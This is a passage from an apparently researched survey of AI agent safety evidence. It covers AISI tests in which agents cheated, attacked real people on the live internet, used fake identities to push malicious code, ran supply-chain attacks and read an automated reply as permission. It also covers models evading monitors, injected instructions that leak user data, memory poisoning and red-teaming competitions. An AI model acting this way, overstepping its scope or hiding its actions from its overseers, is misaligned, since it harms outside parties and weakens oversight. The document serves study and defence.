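The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how often agents break the rules of a test. In its cyber evaluations, AISI hides a "flag", a sequence of letters and numbers, in a simulated environment, and the agent has to find it by breaking into software. Each task has clear rules and an intended route to the flag. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the results for five models, all of which tried to get around the rules in some runs:

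- GPT-5.4: 14.1% (67 of 475 runs)
- GPT-5.6 Sol: 12.6%
- GPT-5.5: 11.4%
- Claude Opus 4.7: 9.1%
- Claude Mythos Preview: 7.8%

These runs involved no planted instructions, so the rule-breaking came from the way the agents pursued their tasks. But AISI's definition of cheating covers shortcuts and workarounds as well as actions the rules explicitly prohibited. Some of this cheating would do no damage outside a test, so the rates don't measure how often agents would cause harm.

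In a test closer to ordinary work, OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent, and used a monitor to flag misaligned behaviour. GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many of the more serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated browsing and office work, OpenAI also found GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely to make unauthorized transactions, lose data, take excessive access or get around controls.

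Some of the drop in flags, however, could reflect behaviour that has become harder to detect. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before acting. When OpenAI instructed it to carry out certain sabotage tasks, it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. The Codex simulation included no such instructions, so the drop is probably mostly real. OpenAI later added a caution to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

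### The July 2026 runs on the live internet

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in one of AISI's tests took action against real people and organizations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The agents had to break into a simulated network, called a cyber range, and retrieve a flag. AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new range with an existing one. Each agent worked in a virtual machine isolated from AISI's other systems. AISI had left internet access on so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous activity.

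In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it considers that several attempts came close to succeeding, because stopping them depended on people being alert.

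Unsanctioned action occurred in about 8% of runs overall, but the rate varied widely between models. It occurred in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%), 1 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3%) and none of the 44 runs with the other five models. One such run is too few to estimate a rate for GPT-5.6 Sol.

According to OpenAI (2026), the agents' prompt listed the networks in scope and named several systems out of scope, but did not specify how the agents could use the internet. AISI had not thought such instructions necessary for models with alignment training. In some runs, an error in the prompt also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules.

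AISI accepts that its own choices partly enabled the behaviour. It arguably told the agents to attack, gave them internet access and left some of them no legitimate way to finish. AISI also thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards rule-breaking solutions. But the faulty prompts can't be the whole explanation, because in some runs an agent behaved this way even though it had the instructions needed to solve the task as intended.

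Most of this was tool misuse. The agents were allowed to use the internet, but they used it for something nobody wanted. They clearly overstepped the scope of their task, but that is different from control amplification. They gained little access that the people running them lacked. A researcher at AISI could have opened the same accounts and submitted the same code without an agent, although neither AISI nor the agents had any right to do so.

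Testing for control amplification would require users with different permissions, such as an employee who may pay 500 euros and an assistant whose account may pay 50,000. ToolEmu, AgentDojo and AISI's cyber ranges weren't built around that comparison. The lack of results on control amplification reflects what researchers have chosen to test, so it can't be used to estimate how common the problem is.

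The July result also depended on one permission, the models' network access. If they had only been allowed to download from a short list of sites, they could have planned the same actions but would have failed to carry out most of them. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations and is now building them into its cyber ranges, along with monitoring that can block an action during a run. It concludes that good containment should not rely on the model to stay within its limits.

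### The September 2026 simulation

On 28 September, AISI published a new test in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install. This time the internet was simulated too, so the agents could not reach any live systems. AISI tested the model before its public release and again switched off the cyber classifiers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never completed an attack on out-of-scope software, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%.

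In a further version of the test, AISI's prompt explicitly limited the agent to a list of local systems. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Astra still "occasionally" completed an attack on a target elsewhere on the simulated internet. This answers part of the objection to the July runs, since the prompt left little doubt about the boundary. "Occasionally" suggests that clearer instructions helped, but they did not prevent every such attack.

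GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither of the older models did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human contractor might also take "use your best judgement" as a yes, so the reply was a poor test of whether the model respects a refusal. The result does show that an approval step offers little protection when nobody is there to answer. A company that runs its invoice assistant overnight would do better to treat unanswered requests as denied.

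The increase from zero to 6.3% to 29.2% could reflect a greater willingness to attack or just more skill, because the rate counts only completed attacks. GPT-6 Astra is certainly more skilled. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, describes a later AISI range that GPT-6 Astra solved in all 11 completed runs and GPT-5.6 Sol never solved. That exercise measured what the models could do when told to attack, and AISI ran it with the internet off. Skill may not explain the whole increase, because Help Net Security quotes AISI as finding a higher rate across a range of unsanctioned activities, including creating fake identities and posting comments from fake accounts, which take less technical skill than a completed attack.

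OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra is better at staying within its authorized scope seems to conflict with these results. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticizes the launch announcement for omitting the independent findings, although the system card describes them. The results can both be right, because OpenAI's simulation used its employees' coding tasks, while AISI's used offensive cyber tasks with the filters off. A model may overstep less often in routine work and more often when an attack seems to be the way to complete the task. Neither figure can be used to estimate how often an agent would overstep in other work, such as filing invoices. Even for cyber work, the 29.2% applies to a model without the safeguards that customers' systems normally have.

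AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of the September test, because the model may have behaved differently after noticing signs that its environment was simulated. This worry is realistic, since the open-source agent OpenClaw, which AISI put in a sandbox earlier in 2026, worked out which organization was running it despite AISI's initial countermeasures. An agent that recognizes a simulation might attack more freely because no real person can get hurt, or it might behave better because it expects someone to grade it.

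Agents can also make the opposite mistake. In another test, run by the security company Irregular, a fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and a misconfiguration gave the model internet access. OpenAI reports that its model broke into the real site, believing it was part of the exercise. AISI can't yet be certain when the agent in the July runs understood that its actions were real. The main evidence is the transcripts, which will become less useful if models reveal less in their written reasoning.

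### When one agent finds what another left behind

AISI meant the agents in the July runs to work independently, but they didn't do so entirely. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts and other material it had left there. Later agents found and used them. One of GPT-5.6 Sol's two unsanctioned actions also began with an access token that another company's agent had left in public view.

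The 10 runs were therefore not independent, so the rates for each model are less certain than they appear from the counts. GPT-5.6 Sol might not have behaved this way if it had been the only model in the test. AgentDojo could not have produced this result because each run starts with a fresh environment, so nothing one agent leaves behind reaches the next. To learn how a failure spreads, researchers have to leave the system's parts connected and track what passes between them, as Ghosh and colleagues did with NVIDIA's research assistant.

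## Experiments on how errors and attacks spread

Even a small error rate adds up over a long task. Suppose each step of the invoice assistant's work goes wrong 2% of the time, and an error at one step makes an error at another no more or less likely. The chance that all 50 steps of a job go right is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36,

so almost two jobs in three contain at least one error. If a check after every step catches and corrects nine errors in ten, the error rate per step falls to 0.2%, and the chance of a flawless job rises to

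0.998⁵⁰ ≈ 0.90.

These figures describe how often errors start. How far one error spreads is a separate calculation, which epidemiologists also use for infections. Suppose each agent that accepts a fault passes it on to R others on average. The first agent affects R others, those affect R² more, and so on. For R below 1, the expected total, including the first agent, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R).

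With R = 0.8, one fault affects five agents on average. With R = 0.9 it affects ten, so a small change in R has a large effect when R is close to 1. At R = 1 or above, a fault can keep spreading until no unaffected agents remain or somebody stops it.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

Real errors often share a cause. If an unusual page layout confuses the assistant, it may misread every invoice in that job and none in the next. In the extreme case, 2% of jobs go wrong at every step and the other 98% contain no errors. The error rate per step is still 2%, but 98% of jobs are flawless, compared with 36% when errors are independent. Fewer jobs fail, but each failed job contains far more errors.

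Correlated errors do more damage when a step and its check share them. Suppose the checker is the same model as the assistant and misses half of the errors because it misreads the same small print, but catches nine in ten of the rest. About 1.1% of steps then remain wrong, and the chance of completing a job without errors falls from 90% to 58%.

The first formula treats every error as permanent, but an assistant can recover from some errors. If it misspells a supplier's name in a search, for example, it may get no results and try again. The formula is therefore too pessimistic for jobs made up mostly of searches and more accurate for jobs made up of payments.

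The formula for spread also assumes that R stays constant and that each affected agent passes the fault to agents that don't have it yet. In a team of five, affected agents soon message others that are already affected, and no fault can affect more than five agents. Agents may also drop a false claim after accepting it.

Qi and colleagues warn that a minor early error can cascade into high-impact actions. This is arithmetically plausible, but how often it happens depends on error rates, checks and connections, which need to be measured.

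### Probes inside a research assistant

Ghosh and colleagues measured how attacks changed as they passed through NVIDIA's AI-Q Research Assistant. In an ordinary test, the tester plants a poisoned document and looks at the finished report. If the attack fails, the tester can't easily tell whether the search never found the document or a later model ignored it. The researchers therefore placed probes inside the system. Injection probes inserted attacks into either the user's request or the text that the search tools returned. Evaluation probes scored the result in the first summary of the sources, at the stage that reflects on and refines that summary, and in the finished report.

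They wrote 22 scenarios. In eight of them, which they call direct, the attack came from the user, who might ask for help with making methamphetamine or for employees' personal details. In the other 14, the indirect ones, the user asked for an innocent report on cystic fibrosis or on Amazon's finances in 2023, and the attack was in the retrieved text. Human testers wrote attacks for each scenario, and Lakera's automated attacker produced variants. Each scenario had 21 attacks, and the team ran each attack five times:

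22 × 21 × 5 = 2,310 runs, and 2,310 × 3 = 6,930 measurements.

Every measurement was a risk score from 0 to 1. In one scenario, the planted text contained instructions for the assistant to add two links to the report and fill in the user's email address and ID number. Adding only the links scored 0.5, and filling in the details as well scored 1. One resulting report had an "Essential Instructions for Report Rendering" section with both links and the user's details.

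| Source of the attack | Mean score, first summary | Mean score, finished report | Finished report as a share of first summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request (direct) | 0.42 | 0.44 | 105% |
| Retrieved text (indirect) | 0.38 | 0.17 | 45% |

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the workflow amplified direct attacks and attenuated indirect ones. The evidence for attenuation is much better.

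The rise for direct attacks is only 0.02, so it is safer to conclude that they survived the workflow than that they grew. Many of the scores came from a judge, a separate language model (GPT-4.1) that compared the output with the attacker's goal. To test the judge, the team had people score 99 finished reports. The judge gave exactly the same score in 76.8% of cases and came within half a point in 98%. The people's mean score was 0.30 and the judge's was 0.27, a gap larger than the rise itself. A constant bias would cancel out between stages, but the team checked the judge only on finished reports, so it is unclear whether the bias was constant. The paper also credits the reflection stage with an 8% reduction for direct attacks, which would mean the score fell before it rose.

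The drop for indirect attacks is too large for a bias of that size to explain. However, the paper's figures for the individual stages need some interpretation. It credits the refining and final stages with risk reductions of 68% and 65%. Two reductions of that size would leave

0.38 × 0.32 × 0.35 ≈ 0.04,

far below the reported 0.17. If 68% and 65% are instead the fractions that remained after each stage, the result is

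0.38 × 0.68 × 0.65 ≈ 0.17,

which matches. The two stages therefore probably removed about a third of the risk each.

### Why some attacks faded

The attacks in the direct and indirect scenarios had different goals, so the experiment can't show that the source of an attack determines whether it survives. A harmful request from the user sets the topic of the report, and every later stage works on that topic. A stray link is unrelated to cystic fibrosis, so a model tidying the report may remove it as irrelevant.

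Relevance can't be the full explanation, because two scenarios planted false facts that fitted the topic and still scored comparatively low. The attack with false financial figures fully succeeded at least once, but the one with false medical facts never did. Other documents in the collection may have contradicted the planted facts. A cleaner experiment would pursue the same goal by both routes, for instance by having either the user or a retrieved document ask for the same false figure.

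In 19 of the 22 scenarios, the attack fully succeeded in at least one of the 105 runs, which the averages don't show. An attacker who can plant many documents may need only one success. The attack never fully succeeded in the other three scenarios. One of these was the scenario closest to a computer worm, in which the planted text tried to make the assistant copy the instructions from one stage to the next.

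The probes for indirect attacks inserted the poisoned text directly into the search results, but a real attacker would first have to write a document that the search would return. The scores for these attacks therefore overstate the probability that an attack succeeds from start to finish, by an amount the experiment didn't measure.

### What the defences did

Ghosh and colleagues then instructed the final stage not to include links or text unrelated to the topic. Across a few scenarios where attacks had worked well, the average score fell by about half, but the attack still fully succeeded in at least one run of each scenario.

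In a separate test, the team tried stronger defences against 2,200 harmful user requests, 200 in each of 11 categories, disguised as scientific topics. One request was for an analysis of ethnic groups' supposed genetic inferiority and for health policies based on it. Without added defences, 24.0% of the attacks succeeded. With stricter prompt rules and a small guardrail model, 3.7% did. The defences also reduced the share of stages that an attack affected, so they limited the spread of attacks as well as removing harmful content from the final report.

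This test covered harmful content in users' requests, so its result may not apply to instructions planted in documents. It also used a model as judge, and the three models the team considered for that job agreed with each other only 66% of the time.

Ghosh and colleagues released 10,796 records of complete runs, including the outputs of intermediate steps, as the Nemotron-AIQ Agentic Safety Dataset. Other researchers can therefore check the scoring. For example, they could rescore the first summaries with a better judge to find out whether the small rise for direct attacks is real.

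The dataset cannot be used to measure tool misuse or control amplification, whichever judge scores it. AI-Q has fixed stages and read-only tools, so an attack could not make the system choose a different tool, add a step or change anything outside the report. The scenarios also set no permission limits to exceed. They show how unwanted text moves through a pipeline, but they leave out the later part of a cascade, in which a system acts on that text. Ghosh and colleagues also tested only attacks, so honest mistakes, such as misreading a currency, might behave differently.

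### What goes wrong in teams of agents

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* is the best-known study of multi-agent failures, and it covers mistakes made without an attacker involved. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 records of runs from seven multi-agent frameworks working on programming, mathematics and general tasks. The systems failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks.

To find out why, six experts read about 150 of the records, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and identified 14 kinds of failure. Three people then labelled a sample independently and refined the definitions until their agreement reached 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model labelled the full collection, and its agreement with the experts was 0.77 on the same scale.

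| Group of failures | Share of all failures found | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | About 44% | Repeating steps, ignoring the task's requirements, not noticing that the task is finished |
| Misalignment between agents | About 32% | Withholding information, guessing instead of asking, acting against one's own reasoning |
| Verification | About 24% | Stopping too early, checking too little, approving wrong results |

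In one run, an agent in charge of a phone app had the username format the app required but didn't pass it on to its supervisor. The supervisor didn't request it, and the system kept failing to log in. This omission affected the rest of the system without any message containing a false statement, so a filter that looked for false statements would not have caught it.

Weak checks can also let errors through. ChatDev, a framework in which agents play the roles of a software company, wrote a chess program and reviewed it. The review checked things like whether the code compiled, but not whether the program followed the rules of chess, and the finished game didn't work. When Cemri and colleagues added a step that checked the result against the task's overall goal, ChatDev's success rate on programming tasks rose by 15.6%. Giving the agents clearer roles raised it by 9.4%. The underlying model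 was the same in both cases, so the system's design caused some of the failures.

Cemri and colleagues counted kinds of failure and didn't trace each error from one agent to the next, so the shares in the table do not measure cascades. For example, an agent that repeats a step may waste time without misleading anyone. The verification group comes closest to measuring spread, since an error that passes a check goes on to the next step or to the user. The models are also old (mostly GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). Newer ones would probably fail less often on the same tasks, but it is harder to guess whether they would fail in the same proportions.

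Errors between agents can also be hard to see. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that wrong runs often finish without any error signal, and that using different models as judges gives different causes for a failure. A company that watches only for crashes would miss many of the wrong runs.

### Does adding agents multiply errors?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is often quoted for its finding that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for agents under a central coordinator. Kim, Gu and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks. They tested 260 combinations in total, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave every design the same tools, prompts and computing budgets.

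In the independent design, several agents work alone and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. In the centralized design, a coordinator assigns and reviews the work. In the decentralized design, agents debate each other, and the amplification figure was 7.8. The hybrid design, which combines a coordinator with some direct messages between agents, had a figure of 5.1.

These numbers do not mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often. They estimate how much extra work arises from failures of coordination, based on the tokens in the records of each run. Kim, Gu and colleagues also report a factor based on completed tasks,

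failure rate of the team ÷ failure rate of the single agent,

and this comes to only about 1.1 to 1.3. It could never have reached 17. The single agent succeeded on 46.6% of tasks on average and failed on 53.4%, so a team that failed every time would have a factor of 1.9.

At least one later paper already overlooks this distinction. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves that when n agents make independent errors, and any surviving error spoils the result, the team's probability of failure is at most n times that of one agent. A coordinator that catches a share d of the errors lowers this limit to n × (1 − d). The paper cites the figures of 17.2 and 4.4 alongside the theorem. But the teams had at most four agents, so a factor of 17.2 would exceed the theorem's limit of four if it measured failure probability.

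Failure rates calculated from the average scores in the study show how much depends on the task:

| Task | Single agent | Independent agents | Centralized team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 65% | 45% | 37% |
| Planning in a Minecraft-style game | 43% | 83% | 72% |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 48% | 56% | 49% |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench) | 66% | 65% | 72% |

Teams did well on financial analysis because the work divides into independent parts, such as regulatory news and company filings. They did badly on planning, where each step depends on the one before. To craft a wall in the game, a single agent looked up the recipe and placed the blocks. A centralized team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although only a third agent's work was needed. All designs had the same budget, so messages between agents used up capacity they needed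 for reasoning.

That is waste, not a spreading error. In a statistical model that included the other measures of coordination, the amplification factor did not significantly predict how well a system performed (p = 0.658). Kim, Gu and colleagues think efficiency and overhead better explain the differences between designs. Spreading errors may still have an effect, but this removes the main reason for quoting 17.2 as a measure of cascades. The independent agents also never read each other's work, so one agent's error could reach the final answer but could not mislead another agent.

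### Following one false claim

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, came closer to measuring a cascade. They planted one false claim in a team of agents, such as the wrong version of a software library, and recorded in each round which agents had adopted it. An agent counted if its output stated or relied on the claim, but not if it mentioned the claim only to reject it.

Their model has two main parameters. In each round, an agent that holds the claim has a probability β of passing it to an agent that reads its output, and δ is the rate at which agents drop it again. The claim grows from a small start if

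β × ρ(A) > δ,

where A is a table of who reads whose output. The spectral radius ρ(A) is a single number calculated from this table, and it rises as messages circulate more. If five agents all read each other, it is 4. The inequality is a close relative of the rule that a fault keeps spreading when R is above 1, with the addition that agents can recover.

| Arrangement of agents | β | δ | Average adoption at the end |
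|---|---|---|---|
| All messages go through a hub | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
| Layers, each passing work to the next | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Layers with messages to the side | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% |
| Every agent can message every other | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The low values of δ are the most worrying part of this result, because they mean that agents almost never dropped the false claim once they had adopted it, whatever the arrangement. When every agent could message every other, each message was less likely to convince its reader, but there were so many messages that nearly all the agents eventually adopted the claim.

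Xie and colleagues fitted β and δ to the same curves they used to test the model, so the close match doesn't show that the model could predict the curves of a new system. The model also assumes that each message is an independent attempt to persuade. But agents built on the same language model may find the same claims convincing, so if one agent adopts a claim, the others are more likely to adopt it too.

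The inequality also misses errors that spread down a strict one-way chain. No output in such a chain returns to an earlier agent, so ρ(A) is zero and the inequality predicts no growth, even if every agent reliably passes the claim to the next. Designers can use it to anticipate errors that circulate, but a low value doesn't show that a simple pipeline is safe.

In the experiments, a hub spread the false claim to everyone, whereas centrally coordinated teams had the lowest error amplification of those that Kim, Gu and colleagues tested. The difference may depend on what the central agent does. A coordinator can stop an error by comparing its workers' answers, but if it accepts the error, it passes it to the whole team. Xie and colleagues also built an add-on that tracks where each claim came from and intervenes when a suspect one spreads. It prevented the false claim from taking hold by the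 end in at least 89% of runs, without changing which agents communicated with each other.

Discussion among agents does not reliably replace such a check. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which agents criticized each other's probability estimates and the group talked a correct minority out of its view. In another case, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. These are individual cases, so they don't show how often such failures happen.

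### When chains amplify faults and when they dampen them

A chain tends to dampen a fault when a later step has both a reason to reject it and other material to use. The best evidence is the fall from 0.38 to 0.17 in the AI-Q experiment, where many of the attacks were requests for things that didn't belong in the report and the system had dozens of genuine documents. The experiment tested only one fixed workflow, but the effect was large.

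Faults persist when they look like a normal part of the task. The harmful requests in AI-Q defined the task, and the false claims in the study by Xie and colleagues were the kind of detail agents expect from each other. The misread invoice is another example. Asking two more agents to read the same faulty record would add cost and perhaps increase confidence, but it would provide no new information.

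A fault can multiply only if the system also has branches or loops. In a straight pipeline, each step feeds one other step, so R can't exceed 1. The invoice record feeds the payment, the budget and the saved note about the supplier. If each of these three accepts a wrong record half the time, R at that point is 1.5. A check on the record that catches nine errors in ten lowers R to 0.15. The same check on the payment alone would leave the budget and the note exposed. The saved note also creates a loop, because next month's job will read it.

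These numbers are counts of affected steps, so they give a wrong payment the same weight as a wrong note, although the payment does more harm. This is a reason to add another check just before any irreversible action.

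## Red-team exercises on deployed products

The research assistant that Ghosh and colleagues tested could only read and summarize, so they could not follow an attack as far as a payment or a deleted file. A red-team engagement can do this because skilled people attack a working product, with its owner's consent, while it has its usual tools and permissions.

A benchmark runs a fixed set of attacks against every system and reports the share that succeed, while a red team picks its own targets and changes its approach after each failure. To test the invoice assistant, a benchmark might send it 600 prepared invoices, whereas a red team might spend two weeks looking for one that gets money out. Andy Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, argues that benchmarks with predefined behaviours and attacks that never adapt create a false sense of security. In *Insights into AI Agent Security from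 a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gives the related reason that real attackers keep looking for new techniques and tailor them to a particular target.

The same freedom makes the results hard to generalize. Companies tend to red-team products that are new, powerful or worrying, and testers spend their time on the attacks that look most promising, so neither the products nor the attacks are a random sample.

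### What Microsoft's testers found

Failures of human approval were the most consistent finding from the year of tests behind Microsoft's revised taxonomy. Microsoft says they happened at "very high frequency". In several engagements, an attack went from an outside input to a serious result, such as stolen data or access to further systems, without any human action after the agent started.

The way red teams work partly explains this finding. Companies usually put approval steps in front of the most dangerous actions, so testers who aim for serious harm have to get past one. An approval step could stop nine attacks in ten and still be bypassed in nearly every successful one. Still, the finding shows that approval alone did not protect these products from skilled attackers. Microsoft recommends stricter approval for actions that are hard to undo or could do a lot of damage.

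Testers often found indirect prompt injection and memory poisoning together. Injected content was the most reliable way into a system, and if the agent saved an injected instruction to memory, one successful injection was enough to affect later sessions.

Memory can increase the number of sessions that a planted instruction affects. Suppose an assistant reads one email containing a planted instruction in each of 20 sessions and follows the instruction 2% of the time. Without memory, an average of 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 sessions go wrong. Now suppose that the first time the assistant follows the instruction, it also saves it to memory and obeys it in every later session. The chance that session k goes wrong is then 1 − 0.98ᵏ, which adds up to an average of about 3.7 sessions out of 20, roughly nine times as many. Real agents will not always obey a saved instruction, so the true increase would probably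 be smaller.

### When every step passes

Microsoft's testers often succeeded with attacks that built up over a long session. Sometimes information introduced early biased later steps, and sometimes the actions escalated gradually. Neither the input nor any one step was clearly abnormal on its own. Detecting these attacks required analysing behaviour across the whole session, which most of the systems could not do.

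Steps that are each acceptable can add up to harm. Suppose an assistant may tell staff a department's total pay but not what any individual earns. An employee asks for the March total, which is 61,000 euros, and then for the April total, which is 64,200. Both answers are correct and allowed by the rules. But one person joined in between and nothing else changed, so the employee can work out that the newcomer earns 3,200 euros a month.

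The two queries together disclosed a salary, but each would pass a check on individual calls, and neither was tool misuse if judged separately. The disclosure was not a cascade either, because no step produced a false output that someone could correct. Whether it was control amplification depends on the employee's other access. If a monthly report lists the same totals, the employee could have subtracted them without the assistant, and the disclosure would belong to none of the three categories.

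This is the best argument for Sotiropoulos's wider definition of tool misuse, which includes harmful sequences of permitted calls. A company that prefers the narrower definition could ask, as a fourth question, whether a reviewer who saw the whole session would have stopped it.

An attack that begins with a planted false claim is a cascade if later steps rely on the claim, which makes such attacks easier to classify. Microsoft reports the two patterns together, so its findings do not show how many of these attacks were cascades.

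Controls for either pattern have to cover more than one call. The payroll assistant could refuse to give a total that would reveal one person's pay when combined with an earlier answer. To counter planted information, Microsoft recommends tracking where each part of a session's text came from and limiting how much outside content can influence the session.

### Frequencies without counts

Microsoft uses phrases such as "high frequency" and "several engagements" to describe how often these failures occurred, but does not give the number of engagements, products or attempts. "High frequency" could mean a failure occurred in most products, in most successful attacks, or many times in a few products. A company deciding whether to redesign its approval step would want to know which of these is true.

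Microsoft's announcement also does not identify which of its 2025 predictions the tests falsified. Some of the confirmed ones are easy to infer, because the 2025 version listed memory poisoning, injected content and failures of human approval as problems that agents make worse, and testers encountered all three often. The announcement describes seven additions to the list and no removals, so it does not show companies still using the 2025 version which entries deserve less attention.

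### The 2025 public competition

Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a public competition with the UK AI Security Institute from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 models to break their rules. More than 62,000 of the attempts succeeded.

These agents were not deployed products. The organizers wrote 44 scenarios with simulated tools, so a successful attack changed nothing outside the test.

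At least one scenario tested control amplification, which AgentDojo and the other benchmarks were not built to measure. An agent working as a medical clerk could look up any of 100 patients' records but had instructions to retrieve only the current user's. Participants took the role of that user and tried to get someone else's record. As with Hardy's compiler, the agent had authority that the user lacked. Direct requests in the chat succeeded 7.8% of the time in the competition's category for breaches of confidentiality, but that category covers many kinds of leaks, so the figure is not a rate for control amplification. Only written instructions limited the clerk's access, and a records service that checked the user's identity would have blocked the request whatever the model did.

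Across all categories, indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct attacks 5.7%. In the AI-Q experiment, by contrast, attacks in retrieved text weakened while direct ones persisted. This may be because AI-Q refined its text in several stages, whereas an agent in the competition could act as soon as it had read the planted text.

The competition produced very different success rates depending on what the organizers counted:

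| What the rate measures | Result |
|---|---|
| Successful attacks as a share of all attempts | About 3.4% |
| Average attack success rate, based on user sessions | 12.7% |
| Share of behaviours that one selected attack could produce, depending on the model | 20% to 60% |
| Share of behaviours that participants produced at least once in each model | 100% |

The first figure comes from dividing 62,000 by 1.8 million. The second is higher, probably because one session could include several attempts. The third comes from a later test in which Zou and colleagues reused attacks that had already worked. A vendor could quote 3.4% and a critic 100% for the same competition. Microsoft's "very high frequency" could also mean quite different numbers.

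### The 2026 successor

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) describes a second competition with a stricter definition of success. It allowed only indirect prompt injection, and in most scenarios an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a particular harmful action and then gave a final reply that showed no sign of it. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

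Harmful actions were more common than these rates suggest, because an attack that the reply revealed did not count. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply hid this in about 53% of those cases:

0.16 × 0.53 ≈ 0.085.

For Claude Opus 4.5, the reply hid the action in about 24% of cases, so a success rate of 0.5% implies harmful actions in roughly

0.005 ÷ 0.24 ≈ 0.02,

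or 2% of attempts. These are approximations because a few scenarios tested only the action or only the reply. For these two models, a user who read only the final reply would have had no warning in between a quarter and a half of the harmful runs. Supervision by reading an agent's own summary is therefore weak, even if the user reads carefully.

The comparison between models is more reliable than the attack success rates, because participants did not know which model they were attacking and similar numbers of people attacked most of the models. However, a few skilled participants had a large influence on the results. More capable models were not reliably more resistant. The correlation between a model's score on a difficult science test and its attack success rate was −0.31, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with so few models.

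Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability in a single turn. Participants could see the conversation and knew which action they had to cause, and the organizers had asked companies to turn off their filters. But the rates are an upper bound only for attackers about as skilled as the participants. OpenAI later ran GPT-Red, its automated attacker, on a copy of the competition's scenarios. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. The competition also excluded attacks that adapt over several turns, which Microsoft's testers found very effective.

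Dziemian and colleagues plan to repeat the competition with new scenarios and newer models. New scenarios prevent participants from reusing old attacks but make it hard to tell from attack success rates whether agents have become safer.

### What a successful attack proves

Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes an attack on an AI agent that runs a working vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red got the live agent to cut an item's price to 50 cents, offer an expensive new item for the same amount and cancel another customer's order. The cancellation was probably control amplification, since customers cannot normally cancel each other's orders. GPT-Red met all three of its goals, which shows that the agent can fail in these ways. However, OpenAI chose the goals and the test covered only one machine,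 so the result is not a success rate for vending machines in general.

The number of successful attacks does not show how many weaknesses a system has. In the 2026 competition, one participant used nearly the same template for 63 successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports a similar problem with automated tools. Researchers retrained copies of a small model on the successful attacks that two tools had found. As many as 19 of 40 new attacks succeeded against the copy trained on 7,132 attacks, compared with at most 11 against the copy trained on 4,282. The researchers think this is partly because the larger collection contained many rewordings of the same few tricks. The test was small, but the same pattern appeared in three of their four setups.

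An unsuccessful attack is weaker evidence than a successful one. No participant broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, but someone with more time or a better method might succeed.

These exercises cannot measure how often failures happen to customers. That rate depends on how many people attack a product, what they know about it and what its filters stop. In the competitions, the organizers recruited the attackers and decided what the attackers could see, and in 2026 they also had the filters turned off. Microsoft tested complete products, but even if it published its counts, they would cover only products its red team had chosen to attack. Estimating the rate in ordinary use requires records of ordinary use, including the many sessions without attacks.

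## Records of deployed systems

Companies log what their agents do but seldom publish the logs, so outsiders who want to know what happens in ordinary use have to rely on public records. These include the tools that developers release for agents, the security flaws that software projects disclose, and incident databases.

### A census of agent tools

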